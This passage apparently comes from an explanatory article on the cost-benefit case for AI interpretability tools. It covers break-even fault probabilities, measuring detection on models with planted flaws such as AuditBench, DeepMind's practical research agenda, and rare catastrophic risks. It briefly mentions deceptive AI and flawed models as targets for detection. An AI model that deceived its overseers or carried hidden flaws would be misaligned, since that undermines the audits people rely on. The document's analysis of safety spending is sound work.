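The row in which existing tests catch 60% is a simple version of Anthropic's worry about written reasoning. The tool is worth nearly three times as much in that row only because the existing tests have become worse. This assumes that the combined detection rate stays at 80%, which is optimistic because the combination includes those weaker tests.

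The last row shows the value of being able to check an answer. If engineers can dismiss a false alarm with $20,000 of work instead of delaying the release, the tool recovers its cost within three releases.

### The inputs nobody knows

The five-release result is barely positive. It becomes a loss if the chance of a fault is below about 1.8% instead of 2%, or if the analysis improves detection by less than 8.9 percentage points. Even a free tool would lose money if fewer than about 1% of releases had a serious fault, because false alarms would cost more than the analysis saved.

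A company can usually get a price quote for the tool and estimate the cost of a delay. It can measure false alarms by running the analysis on models it believes are sound, though it can't be certain they are.

A developer can't know the chance of a serious fault nearly as well. If the true figure were 2%, it would still have a 36% chance of seeing no serious faults in 50 releases. If the figure were 1%, that chance would be 61%. A clean record over 50 releases would therefore do little to show which figure is right, even though the tool is worth $51,000 per release at 2% and only $500 at 1%. Models also change so much between releases that the record from old ones may not apply to new ones.

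The improvement in detection is hard to measure too. To distinguish a 70% detection rate from an 80% one by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need to test each method on about 290 separate faults. Even AuditBench has only 56 flawed models, and tools may find natural faults more or less often than its planted ones. A company could try to estimate the cost of a missed fault from past incidents, but there have been few, and the next may be of a different kind.

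The calculation is still useful because it shows how likely a fault must be for the analysis to be worth doing. Managers who can't estimate the chance of a fault precisely may still agree that it is well above or well below the break-even point of 1.8%. If the plausible range includes values on both sides of that point, they can look for a cheaper tool or a faster way to dismiss false alarms, since they can control those inputs.

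### Research that pays late

Some researchers think this way of deciding is wrong for basic science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance. They asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before developing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that should work within ten years. For that kind of research, any figure in the formula would be a guess, and a cautious guess would be close to zero.

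The argument for exploratory research is stronger for a large funder than for a single company. Suppose an exploratory project costs $200,000 and one in 100 such projects leads to a discovery worth $50 million. A funder that pays for 100 projects spends $20 million and gets back $50 million on average, though it still has a 37% chance of getting nothing. A company that pays for one project has a 99% chance of getting nothing. If the company publishes its discoveries and captures only a tenth of their value, its expected return on $200,000 is $50,000. Governments, foundations and the largest laboratories can therefore have good reason to fund research that an ordinary company should not.

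DeepMind's team accepts much of this. It grants that it might be favoring quick wins over breakthroughs, and it wants part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven research. But it expects that researchers already do too much of this work, because many of them find it the most appealing kind, so it thinks the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a practical one. The two-week limit is meant to make researchers decide consciously whether to continue, and those who see signs of progress can carry on. The team thinks persevering with a great idea is easy compared with knowing which ideas are great.

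Another commenter went further, saying that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical improvements. Neither commenter gave figures, and famous scientists are a poor sample for estimating how often curiosity-driven research proves useful.

A measurable task can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind programme, objects that the programme doesn't explain how researchers would find out. DeepMind's team tells them to attack their own measures, but not when, how or with whose help. The team also recommends discussing progress with somebody outside the project. This could help, but regular checks are of little use if that person looks at the same misleading score.

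### Rare catastrophes

These estimates are least reliable for the faults that worry safety researchers most. A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $1 million, the same as a 2% chance of losing $50 million. Raising detection by ten percentage points would again be worth $100,000. But it would be worth $1 million if the chance were one in 100,000, and $10,000 if it were one in 10 million. A company couldn't tell from past releases which probability was right. It also can't lose more than it owns, so even a correct calculation of its own losses would leave out most of the harm to other people.

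Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics said the survey's framing encouraged alarming answers. Henry argues that understanding AI is worthwhile whatever the odds, and that the odds should affect only how much people spend on it. That is a reasonable case for spending something, but a developer also has to decide how much to spend and choose between interpretability and other safeguards.

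The pragmatists propose measuring how well methods work on models with planted flaws, since nobody can test them on a real catastrophe. Nanda told Wiblin that even a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AI would be "incredibly helpful" as one safeguard among several.

A developer could set its total safety budget as a matter of policy, then use measured results to divide it. The unknown probability and cost of the catastrophe would still affect how large the budget should be, but they would matter much less to the choice between an SAE and another month of red-teaming, because they multiply the benefit of each option equally. If the two options produced equally costly false alarms, the developer would only need to know which one caught more faults for the same money.
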